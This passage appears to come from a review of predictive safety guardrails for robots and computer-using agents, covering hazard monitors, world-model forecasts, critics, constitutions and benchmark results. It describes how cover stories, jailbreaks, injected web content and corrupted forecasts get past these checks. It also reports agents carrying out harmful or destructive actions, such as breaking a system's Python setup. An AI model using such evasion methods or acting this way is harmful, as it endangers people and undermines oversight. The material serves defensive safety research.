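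Safe-Guard also outscored ten general-purpose models on a set of 300 questions, each showing a scene and a chunk and asking whether a hazard would follow. Safe-Guard scored 94.2%. The best general-purpose model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 73.0%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72.5%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 70.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. The general-purpose models mostly missed collisions when the commands were joint angles for two arms. In questions with a knife and a hand, they reacted to the knife's presence, not the hand's position.

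The comparison favors Safe-Guard, which was trained on thousands of examples from the same simulators, with the same kinds of hazard. The general-purpose models received no examples, no definition of a hazard and no predicted images. With richer inputs and one example of each category, the best of them reached 81.0%. The comparison is still good evidence that a model's general knowledge doesn't enable it to interpret raw joint commands.

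To test whether detection prevents hazards, the researchers ran the whole system in new simulated scenes on four of the training tasks, including hanging up a mug and passing an object between two arms. Over 400 trials, the system reduced the share with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. The ContactGuard-style monitor, which rejected the same number of chunks, reduced it to 15.3%. In a smaller run, rejecting the same number of chunks at random barely helped, so the benefit came from rejecting the right ones. On four unfamiliar tasks, the hazard rate fell from 29.8% to 17.3%, a smaller but still useful improvement.

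None of this reduced the robot's success at its tasks. Safe-Guard wrongly rejected 5.3% of harmless chunks in the 400 trials. If those errors were independent, about two thirds of 20-chunk tasks would include at least one false alarm. But after a false alarm, the robot only makes a short retreat and tries again, whereas a guardrail that blocks whole plans would have ended the task. The check takes 32 milliseconds.

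The conventional collision check used for comparison had the exact geometry of the simulated scene, which a real robot never has, and rejected as many chunks as Safe-Guard.

| Trials with a hazard, out of 400 | Contact | Loss of support |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52 | 56 |
| Collision check | 11 | 49 |
| Safe-Guard | about 18 | 25 |

(The figure of 18 is Safe-Guard's total minus losses of support.) Geometry can show that an arm will hit a table but not that a mug will slide off its hook. The collision check seems to have prevented contacts slightly better, so a designer with a good map would have reason to use both.

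For the physical tests, Shan and colleagues used 258 examples to adapt Safe-Guard to a real arm, then staged three kinds of hazard in 20 layouts each. Without a check, 43 of the 60 runs ended in a hazard. With Safe-Guard, 6 did, compared with 11 for the ContactGuard-style monitor and 19 for a depth-camera collision check. Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without an obstacle. The reduction from 43 to 6 is convincing for these scenarios, but the difference between 6 and 11 could be partly due to chance.

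### What the imagined future contributes

Safe-Guard also receives the current images and the commands, so it might work without a prediction. Shan and colleagues tested this by retraining it with different inputs. Adding the chunk's predicted outcome raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over the current images alone, while adding the policy's usual prediction raised it by only 1.1. The chunk's predicted outcome helped more with losses of support (7.9 points) than with contacts (2.6 points), since the commanded position often reveals a collision but not a slip.

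The effect was clearer when the robot was moving. Hazards occurred in 16.8% of the 400 simulated trials without predicted images and 10.8% with them. On the real arm, hazards occurred in 13 of 60 runs without predicted images and 6 with them. So a trained classifier that receives the scene and the commands provides most of the protection, and prediction removes a good part of the remaining hazards.

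Using the policy's own video expert means that one network both acts and predicts, and the survey by Wang and colleagues warns that the two functions can then fail together. If the network fails to detect a hand on the table, it may steer toward the hand and also predict a harmless result. Safe-Guard's access to the real camera images gives some protection against this. In these tests, the shared network did better than a separately trained world model of the same design (89.7% to 87.6%), but an average over ordinary scenes is weak evidence about the rare cases in which both functions fail.

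### Testing a policy in generated video

A world model that is too slow or unreliable to check every motion can still help test a robot before it is deployed. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record after a series of movements. The VLA under test uses the generated images to choose its next actions, and Veo generates the images that follow. This avoids much of the difficulty of making a physics simulator look real enough for a VLA.

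The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy. Veo ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, though they were too low overall. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. These were unfamiliar objects, followed by a new background.

For safety tests, an image editor added hazards to pictures of the robot's table. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only scenes whose danger depended on the image and the instruction together. In one scene, a hand was close to a red block and the user said "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand. In another video, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers then rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

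This is encouraging because nobody had to endanger a person or a laptop to find the problem. But Choromanski and colleagues give examples without error rates, so we don't know how many predicted dangers would be false or how many real ones Veo would miss. Each video lasts only eight seconds, people had to score the results, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact. Such errors are tolerable in a search for weaknesses, where a person can check each finding, but not in a guardrail that must work without human review.

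### Learning from accidents

All of these systems learned mainly from accidents such as dropped bags, missed grasps, collisions and slips. WAtcher's data includes a few semantic dangers, mostly sharp objects near hands and animals. None of the systems was trained or tested on malicious instructions. The Veo study left out requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, on the grounds that a separate filter could catch them without a rollout.

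An accident usually looks like a mistake, with an arm in the wrong place or an object falling, but a robot that carries out a harmful request competently may move just as it does in a good demonstration. For example, it might grip a kettle firmly, carry it smoothly and pour without spilling outside the target. If the target is a person's lap, a classifier trained to recognize accidents may accept the action even when the world model predicts the scene correctly. Attackers can also interfere with the prediction itself by manipulating the images or data it depends on.

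More labeled hazards would help, but somebody would have to think of each one. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a more flexible latent safety filter. While the robot is in use, someone can give the filter a picture of an outcome to avoid. A picture of water on a lap could work for the kettle. The filter would not help with the cream cheese meant to make a dog sick, because the cream cheese looks harmless in any picture.

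## Asking a language model to predict and criticize the outcome

Language models learn from text that describes scalds, poisonings, short circuits and many other accidents that no robotics team has staged and recorded. They can therefore predict an outcome in words without labeled recordings of robots doing harm. However, general-purpose models did poorly on the raw joint commands in WAtcher's tests, so this kind of check mostly works on steps named in words, such as "pour the kettle into the mug".

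### The loop

Before the agent carries out an action it has proposed, a language model receives the action, a description of the scene and some safety rules. The model predicts what the scene will look like afterward and what could go wrong. If the prediction is advisory, the agent reads it and can go ahead anyway. If it is enforced, the guardrail blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high, and the agent has to propose another one, which goes through the same check.

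For the kettle commands, good predictions might look like this:

| Proposed action | Predicted next state | Predicted later risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp object 7 | The gripper holds a kettle of very hot water | Low, if the kettle stays away from people |
| Move to the position | The kettle is above a seated person | A tilt or a jolt would scald them |
| Rotate the wrist 110 degrees | Hot water pours onto the person | Serious burns |

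An enforced check would stop the robot from moving the kettle because of the later risk. If the model predicted only the next state, the check might allow the move, since no one would have been hurt while the kettle was still in the air. An advisory check would warn the agent about the later risk, but an agent that had accepted a cover story could ignore the warning.

Later work adapts a design for agents that operate computers. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. This fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depended on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A guardrail that checks only the current screen and the proposed action would probably approve the change.

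SafePred has a language model, W, write two predictions for each proposed action:

(ŝ_{t+1}, ẑ_{t:T}) = W(s_t, a_t, I, P, H_t, P_t),

where s_t describes the current screen, a_t is the action, I is the task, P is a set of written safety policies, H_t is the last few steps and P_t is the agent's current plan. The short-term prediction, ŝ_{t+1}, describes the next screen. The long-term prediction, ẑ_{t:T}, describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It isn't a rollout. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating step after step in words because the predicted states drift away from what would really happen.

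The model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts that list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action and explains the risk to the agent, which revises its plan and tries again.

On one set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share in which a GPT-4o agent complied with the policies from 87% to 99%. On a second set, made up of attacks hidden in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, rising from 22% to 35% on the first set and from 63.1% to 97.6% on the second. With a guardrail that gave feedback without predicting anything, the agent complied in 93% and 92.9% of tasks, but completed fewer than with SafePred.

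It is less clear how much of this comes from prediction. When Chen and colleagues had several guardrails label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail without prediction. Such a small difference suggests that much of SafePred's advantage comes from the advice it gives after blocking an action. With less capable models as predictors, compliance stayed at 92% to 94%, but the models often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous, and task success fell to between 19% and 24%, about the same as with no guardrail.

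Moving this design to a robot raises a problem with the task description, I. SafePred assumes that the agent isn't malicious and that the danger comes from its surroundings or its own poor reasoning. If the user is the attacker, the task description may contain the cover story. The guardrail can withhold the description from the predictor, as in intent reconstruction, but then the predictor can't tell whether an odd action serves a legitimate task.

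### Self-critique and separate critics

The agent can also write the criticism itself. *HomeGuard* (2026), a paper on household guardrails, describes earlier systems of both kinds. Poex adds safety constraints and plan-checking steps to the agent's own prompt, while ThinkSafe intercepts each action and evaluates its potential harm.

Self-critique within the agent's own conversation takes little extra compute, and the conversation already contains all the details of the task. But it also contains whatever misled the agent. If the agent has accepted a user's false claim that the figure in the chair is a shop dummy, its criticism will probably rest on the same mistake. The guardrail can avoid this by making a fresh call to the same model without the conversation. Even a separate question about the same instruction can help, as GPT-6 Astra's answers before the robot-arm trials showed.

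A fresh call to the same model doesn't fill gaps in its knowledge, though. If the model doesn't predict that water will spread an oil fire, it will write a plan to pour water on a burning pan of oil and then approve it. A critic built on a different model may catch the mistake, but models trained on similar text often have similar gaps.

A designer can also run the loop before the robot is in use. One model invents hazardous scenes, the planner writes code for them, and a critic predicts what the code would cause. The designer then adds lessons such as "check who is below before tilting a container" to the planner's prompt. This adds no model calls while the robot works, but no physical test checks the critic's predictions, so a wrong prediction can put a wrong lesson in the prompt.

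### How well language models predict physical effects

Refusing a harmful command and predicting what an action will do are separate abilities, and *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests each one on its own. Some of its 942 household scenarios contain an openly malicious command. The others contain an ordinary command with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich still in its flammable wrapping, where the right response is to accept the command and unwrap the sandwich first.

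The tests cover four abilities:

- Refusal: given a command and a description of the room, decide whether to accept.
- Goal interpretation: state which facts will be true at the end.
- Transition modeling: for a malicious command, predict an action's dangerous effects, and for an ordinary one, name the conditions that must hold for the action to be safe.
- Action sequencing: write a full plan for an ordinary command, which a program then runs step by step to see whether it works and includes the necessary precautions.

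The models had to answer the last three in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. PDDL uses preconditions and effects like those in the symbolic checkers, but here the language model has to supply them.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious commands refused | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Dangerous effects predicted (score out of 100) | 54.1 | 55.3 |
| Conditions for safety named (score out of 100) | 62.1 | 46.6 |
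| Safe, working plans | 41.8% | 44.8% |

Both models recognized almost every malicious command and accepted every ordinary one, but they were much worse at working out what actions do. The most common fault in the failed plans was a missing step, often the precaution itself. Missing steps caused 34% of o1's plans and 33% of GPT-4o's to fail. Most models were also better at relations between objects, such as one thing being on top of another, than at conditions of a single object or person, which include many that matter for safety, such as "slippery" or "killed".

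These scores somewhat understate the models' physical knowledge, because predictions lost points when they differed from the reference answer, and some errors had nothing to do with physics. About one plan in eight from these two models, for instance, failed because of grammar. One reasoning model correctly predicted the effects of putting an object down, but its further reasoning led it to add an effect that wasn't in the reference and leave out one that was. GPT-4o and o1 are also old models. Still, a guardrail that predicts outcomes depends on the ability they were weak at. A model can refuse the command "pour hot water on her" and still fail to predict that a wrist rotation will pour the water on her.

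A written description of a room also helps the model a good deal. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives models camera images instead. It has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks, some of which appear only once the robot starts work. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may discover only after opening the cabinet that the plate is dirty. The benchmark checks each precaution at the moment it matters, so wiping the plate after putting the apple on it counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks fine.

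Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. One was a general reminder to consider hazards. Another told the model to list the risks and then plan around them, a simple form of self-critique. The third stated the exact safety conditions.

| Model and prompt | Precautions taken | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 61.5% | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, lists risks first | 69.1% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
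| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 73.5% | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists risks first | 78.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |

Across all the models, listing the risks first raised the share of precautions taken by 9.3 points and lowered task completion by 9.4. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks and no more of them safely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe completion rose by 10 points with little loss in overall completion. A designer who read only the averages might wrongly conclude that self-critique always lowers task completion as much as it increases precautions.

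With the exact safety conditions in the prompt, GPT-4o took 91.2% of precautions and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 92.2%. So these models could plan around hazards they were told about, but mostly failed to notice them on their own. Precautions that have to come before a risky step were especially hard. With only the general reminder, GPT-4o took 16.7% of these, compared with 81.5% of those that come afterward, such as turning off the stove. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later precautions from its list of past actions, but has to look closely at the scene to identify the earlier ones. Drawing boxes around the objects in the image raised the share of hazards that models identified by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Having models caption the scene themselves didn't help, probably because the captions left out the spatial details.

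A task in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) shows the same weakness at its most extreme. GPT-4o had to choose a suitable container, put food in it and prepare it for heating. It achieved the heating goal in 48% of trials, but never while also meeting the safety conditions.

### Advice and vetoes in the household

Newer models have not settled whether prediction makes a robot safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran four recent models through Lu and colleagues' household tasks in three ways. Let x_t be the situation, π the agent, W the predictor and P the safety rules. With no prediction, the agent simply acts:

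a_t = π(x_t).

With advisory prediction, the agent may call the predictor as a tool, receive a forecast r̂_t and reconsider:

r̂_t = W(x_t, a_t, P),  a′_t = π(x_t, a_t, r̂_t).

With enforced prediction, the guardrail obtains the forecast whether or not the agent wants it, and a gate G decides whether the action may run:

b_t = G(r̂_t).

The predictor followed SafePred's design. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor. The table shows the share of household tasks that each agent completed while passing every safety check.

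| Model | No prediction | Advisory | Enforced | Tasks in which the agent asked for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |

The agents hardly ever asked for advice, so the advisory column is weak evidence of whether advice helps, but it does give a rough idea of the noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor, yet its safe completion was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. That drop must have come from chance or from differences in how the runs were set up, so differences of this size elsewhere in the table deserve little weight. Under enforced prediction, GLM's 7-point loss may be a real effect, and Gemini's gain of nearly 13 points probably is.

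Gemini's result is the best evidence in these tests that enforced prediction can help in a household. The gain is larger, from 23.0% to 43.7%, if we exclude tasks that ended without enough information to confirm whether they were safe. The agent completed 92.6% of tasks instead of 96.2%, which many owners would accept, but they would be less happy that most tasks still weren't confirmed safe.

For GPT-5.6-Terra, enforced prediction lowered task completion from 97.5% to 94.0% and raised the share of actions that failed from 6.1% to 12.7%. An action fails when the simulator can't carry it out, for example because the robot tries to switch off something that has no switch. A critic that can't distinguish possible precautions from impossible ones may lead the agent to attempt actions like these.

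In one recorded run, the robot had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a power strip. When the agent proposed pouring, the predictor correctly warned that the strip was live and recommended switching it off. The agent tried, but the simulator reported that the strip couldn't be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate therefore allowed the action, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

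The prediction was right the first time, and the danger was the same the second time. The only change was that the recommended precaution had failed, which should have made the guardrail more cautious. Recording as a separate fact that the strip was live would have kept the pour blocked, and the agent might then have moved the mug.

In these household tasks, the danger comes from robot mistakes rather than malicious users. The original benchmark also leaves out people who move around or interfere, so its scores don't measure how often a critic would flag a kettle being held over someone's lap.

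### Agents that don't use good forecasts

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave agents perfect forecasts, so if an agent ignored its predictor, bad forecasts could not be the reason. In four simulated tasks, including pushing boxes in a puzzle game and moving objects with a robot arm, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before committing to it. The study measured task success, not safety, and tested nine models that are now a generation or more old.

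Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine models, even though it should have made the tasks easier. It raised average success slightly for two models and made no difference for one. On the robot-arm task, seven of the nine did worse with the copy. GPT-4o's success there fell from 51% to 46%, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 41% to 32%. Some agents used the copy far more often than others. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and its average success fell by 8 points, while GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and gained 1 point.

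Qian and colleagues examined individual runs to find out what went wrong. Some agents simulated the same kind of action repeatedly and replanned without making progress. Others misread the result or lost track of the task. Runs with more simulations tended to end worse, perhaps partly because agents simulate more on hard tasks. Instructing the agents to simulate before every action reduced average success further on all four tasks.

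They also noticed that the models tended to use a simulation to confirm a guess, mostly in visual questions where a video generator supplied the forecast. If the guess was wrong, the model could request a picture that fitted it and become more confident in the mistake. Similarly, an agent acting on the assumption that it is watering a plant might request a forecast of whether tipping the kettle will water the plant, and receive one that covers the plant but omits the person.

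They suggest having the agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results. FOREWARN does this in robotics, choosing among six predicted outcomes. For a guardrail, the comparison should include doing nothing, so that the agent can choose not to pour if every way of pouring is bad.

They also propose splitting the work into separate modules. One decides whether to simulate or act, one compares outcomes with expectations, and one tracks the goal and releases information when needed. Enforced prediction already does part of this, because the guardrail, not the agent, decides when to simulate. But the guardrail can only reject an action. The agent still has to understand why the action was rejected and think of a better one, which many of these agents did poorly.

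### Predicting several steps ahead

The forecasts in Zhao and colleagues' tests were far from perfect, and they became less reliable further ahead. The team stopped recorded runs at some action and asked a model whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. Counting the current action as the first, the predictions went as far as the third action in the household tasks and the sixth in a separate set of office-style computer tasks.

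The most important measure here is recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. Accuracy, the share of all actions it labels correctly, can be high even when recall is low. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and the predictor flags three of them and nothing else. Its accuracy is 93%, but its recall is 30%, and seven risky actions go ahead.

Zhao and colleagues found that in several models, accuracy stayed fairly steady as the predictions reached further ahead, while recall often dropped sharply after the current action. Models were also worse at naming the rule that a later action would break. The decline wasn't uniform, and some household results recovered at the third action. Having the model write out each intermediate step instead of answering directly didn't consistently help.

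Giving the predictor the exact rules for the task could improve recall. With only general safety advice, or rules extracted from other tasks, predictors for household tasks often had high accuracy but weak recall. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models handle hazards much better once somebody has named them. It also suggests that a general instruction such as "avoid harm" may not be enough.

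Part of the difficulty came from this test's setup, which gave the predictor the current action but not the later ones. It therefore had to predict what the agent would do next as well as what would result. A guardrail that checks a finished plan already has the later actions. In the kettle example, its input at the grasp would include the upcoming wrist rotation above the chair. Long-range prediction should therefore be easier with complete plans, though these experiments don't show by how much. This doesn't help with a robot that chooses each action as it goes, because there is no complete plan to check.

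### Corrupted predictions on computer tasks

The results for office-style tasks differed from those for household tasks. In the office-style tasks, agents handled reports, reservations and complaints under rules about which tools and information they could use. A safety score from 0 to 100 measured how well an agent followed those rules, and a completion score measured how much of the task it finished. Enforced prediction raised the safety score of all four models, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. It hardly affected the completion scores of Gemini and Qwen, but lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's by 4.7 points and GLM's by 8.4.

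Advisory prediction raised the safety score for two models and lowered it for the other two. The agents consulted the predictor much more often here, in 25% to 47% of tasks, and usually changed their next action afterward, but the change rarely made an unsafe action safe. In one run, an agent asked the predictor about a compliance report it had drafted. The predictor found no violation, and the agent filed the report, which the benchmark marked as breaking an access rule.

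A separate critic did no better than self-prediction in these tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B predicted the outcomes of its own actions under enforcement, its safety score rose by 8.3 points. The score rose by 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the predictor and by 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each gain was measured against its own baseline run, so the exact differences between them aren't reliable, but there is no sign here that a second model's independence helps much.

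Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts, on the computer tasks only, to test whether the agents were using the content of the forecasts. Four of the changes kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky but spoiled the explanation. They removed it, replaced it with an unrelated sentence such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents," garbled its key words, or substituted filler of about the same length. A fifth change reversed the verdict, so the guardrail treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky.

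Replacing normal feedback with the unrelated sentence raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also became safer and less productive when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled. So a sensible explanation helped these agents finish their work but wasn't what made them safer.

The experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from interrupting the agent and asking it again. A blocked agent has to propose something else, and it may choose more carefully simply because its previous choice was refused. The experiment doesn't show that the verdicts were useless, since those four versions kept the original verdict.

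The table below includes the reversed verdicts and a test in which the guardrail ran each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the real result instead of a forecast. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal enforced prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
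| Reversed verdict | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversing the verdicts produced the highest safety scores, because the agents got almost nothing done and so had few chances to break rules. A safety score is therefore of little use without a completion score.

A better test of the interruption effect would block the same number of actions at random. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test, but Shan and colleagues ran one on motor commands when they tested WAtcher, and random rejections barely reduced hazards. A language-model agent may respond differently because it can reconsider its reasons when an action is blocked. Being asked again might be enough if the agent had merely overlooked the person in the chair. But if a malicious user had told it to pour, it would probably look for another way to do so, and only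 a correct verdict on each attempt would stop it.

Qwen and GLM were no safer with a sandbox, which shows what an action actually does, than with ordinary forecasts. This suggests that better predictions alone would not solve the problem. Violations still occurred later in the runs. The sandbox tests one action at a time, so it can correctly approve a step that later becomes part of a violation. An agent can also forget what an earlier check revealed.

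Gemini-3.7-Flash, by contrast, seemed to use the content of what it was told. Removing, garbling or replacing the explanation lowered both its safety and completion scores. Real results from the sandbox raised its safety score by 10 points over normal forecasts, with slightly higher completion. It was also the model that benefited from enforced prediction in the household tests. Agreement between two test sets for one model is modest evidence, but it makes a reasonable case that prediction helps agents that can act on it. A designer can check whether a particular robot's model can do this by corrupting its forecasts in simulation and seeing whether the results change.

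## Judging a predicted effect when the harm lies in context or purpose

Even when a forecast is perfect, something still has to decide whether the predicted event is harmful. This step is easy to overlook when the forecast is "water at 90 °C will land on a seated person", because everybody agrees that scalds are harmful. It is harder when the forecast is "the ring will be in the bin", because the harm depends on whether the ring is a toy or somebody's wedding ring.

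### Four standards of harm

The oldest standard is a physical threshold, which sets a maximum force, speed or weight. ISO 10218 covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. A program can compare a simulator's log with such a limit exactly, and a cover story doesn't change the result. But the kettle plan would pass ordinary limits on force and payload, because a full kettle weighs only a few kilograms and falling water exerts little force. The check would block the plan only if a designer had added a limit on hot liquid reaching a body.

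Language models apply such limits badly when working from a picture. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models an image and a written limit, such as a payload of 10 kg per arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models, all from 2025, pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. It is better to have a program compare the numbers, using a measured weight where possible.

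A list of forbidden states, such as "no hot water on a person", covers harms that a force limit misses. It blocks the kettle plan, but it doesn't block the same plan with a cat asleep in the chair unless the list also covers cats. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which adds a final safety layer built on constraints set by hand, acknowledges that writing all the constraints for a task can be demanding.

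Written principles, such as "avoid harming living things", cover both the person and the cat, and both hot water and hot soup, but a model has to interpret them. With open judgment, the designer writes no rules and asks a model whether the predicted outcome is acceptable.

| Standard | Hot water on a person | Hot water on a cat | Hot water in a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on force and payload | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
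| "No hot water on a person" | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Avoid harming living things" | Blocked, if the model applies the rule correctly | Blocked, on the same condition | Usually allowed |
| Open judgment | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Usually allowed |

### Writing a constitution for a robot

The most detailed work on written principles comes from Google DeepMind. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use "constitution" to mean a set of plain-language rules that goes into a model's prompt. They generated most of their rules from imagined dangers:

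1. Given a real photo of a home or office, a model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw.
2. An image generator adds it to the photo.
3. The model invents contexts for the new scene, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
4. A merging program goes through the rules and skips any that repeat or conflict with those already chosen.

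A model can then amend each rule by inventing a situation in which the rule gives the wrong result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids injuring a human, which would prevent a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended version requires the robot to minimize harm.

To test the constitutions, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether instructions were undesirable and measured how often its judgments matched people's. In an adversarial version, the team prompted the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

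| Constitution | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The rules helped a well-behaved model only a little, but they helped far more when the prompt had corrupted the model's judgment. Part of that gap arose because the model without a constitution was asked a vaguer question. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules are more robust because a model can apply "do not exit the fenced area" without any sense of right and wrong. A two-line constitution based on what a good person would do reached 88.8% in the normal test but only 61.3% in the adversarial one. Specific rules take space, however, and the longest constitution in the table, at about 300,000 characters, is slow to process and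 hard to review. The 32-rule version does nearly as well at a twenty-fourth of the length.

In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one. They are surely right, but relying on common sense removes some of the constitution's protection, because attackers try to corrupt the model's common sense.

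They also tested a second model as a check on a self-driving system that an attacker had already jailbroken. The second model received the camera images and the dangerous command. With suitable prompts, it caught all seven kinds of attack, such as a command to ignore a stop sign, even without a constitution. They left out robots that receive only text. An attacker can tell such a robot that it is carrying a cake when the package is a bomb, and then no rule about bombs applies.

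Newer models still have this difficulty. *Refusals That Bend* gave a constitution to Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google's planning model from July 2026, and found that the model's refusals were stable when the instruction named the hazard or the scene showed it, but less stable when the hazard arose only from carrying out the instruction in that scene.

### The same motion with a different object

Open judgment works best on a described situation. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the leading models identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The top score was 74% when models had to judge whether a particular action would raise or lower the risk, which is the judgment a guardrail has to make. In two of Sun and Zhang's trials with a real arm, the agent rubbed a computer's bare memory module with a wet tissue and poured water over it, although the module was plainly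 visible to the wrist camera. They ran each task once, so the trials don't give a failure rate.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) isolate context with pairs of tasks that require the same motion. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained four VLAs on the safe versions only, and as the models improved on those, they also improved on the unsafe ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of unsafe ones in simulation. On a real arm, with a soft dummy standing in for a baby, it completed 46.0% and 39.6%.

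Even these figures understate the danger, because a clumsy robot may drop the knife just before handing it over. In simulation, π0 came within one step of completing the harm in 61% of unsafe runs.

Outcome prediction should help with these tasks, because the two versions end in different states. But the forecast has to record what each object is, because a log of positions and forces looks much the same whether the baby is holding a toy or a knife.

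Chen and colleagues tested a judge without a predictor. Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, received the instruction and the camera image and could hold the arm still before the critical moment. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards (damaged or lost belongings). It also flagged 33% of the safe tasks in the fire category. The model can probably identify a ring as valuable but doesn't classify losing one as unsafe. If so, a written principle might help where a better forecast wouldn't. One of the generated robot constitutions includes an instruction to respect other people's property.

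Training the VLA itself was more effective. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the robot approaches the objects and then withdraws. On the real arm, completed harm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss on safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike.

### The same act for a different reason

Suppose a user asks the robot to turn on a stove, either to cook dinner or to burn someone. The world model T forecasts the outcome T(s, a) from the kitchen's present state s and the robot's plan a. The user's reason isn't an input. If the kitchen and the plan are the same, the forecast is the same, so a judge that receives only the forecast must allow both requests or block both, however accurate the model's physics is.

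Some pairs of requests look identical only because the forecast stops too early. One user in Karne and Balaji's experiment has a cat that settles on the stovetop whenever the family leaves the kitchen. A forecast that ran until the evening and included this habit would show the cat burning its paws. The user's motive would then hardly matter, because the stove would burn the cat just as badly if the user only wanted to make soup. A sensible guardrail would respond to the danger in either case, perhaps by delaying the command until someone could watch the stove. But the robot would need information about the cat's habits, and language models already miss risks a few actions ahead.

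Other pairs stay identical until a person acts. Suppose the user plans to press a housemate's hand onto the hot stove. The housemate may be in the kitchen every evening, so the two futures differ only once the user grabs the hand. To predict that, a model would have to predict the user's choice, and the user's stated reason may be the only evidence of it. If the user gives no reason, even an attentive human helper would turn on the stove.

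### Testing guards with harmful reasons

Karne and Balaji measured what happens when the user does give a reason. They used five tasks in a simulated kitchen, including turning on the stove, putting cream cheese in a bowl and putting a wine bottle on a cabinet. A language model wrote 15 harmful reasons for each task, each with three degrees of explicitness and a harmless control of similar length. The request stayed the same throughout. Two models checked the results, and 51 of the 75 reasons passed.

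The robot runs used seven reasons per task, with each version started from five layouts, which gave 175 runs per row of the table below. The robot ran π0.5, a successor to π0. The guards were the text classifiers Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

| Reason | Example for "turn on the stove" | Task completed | Flagged by guards | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
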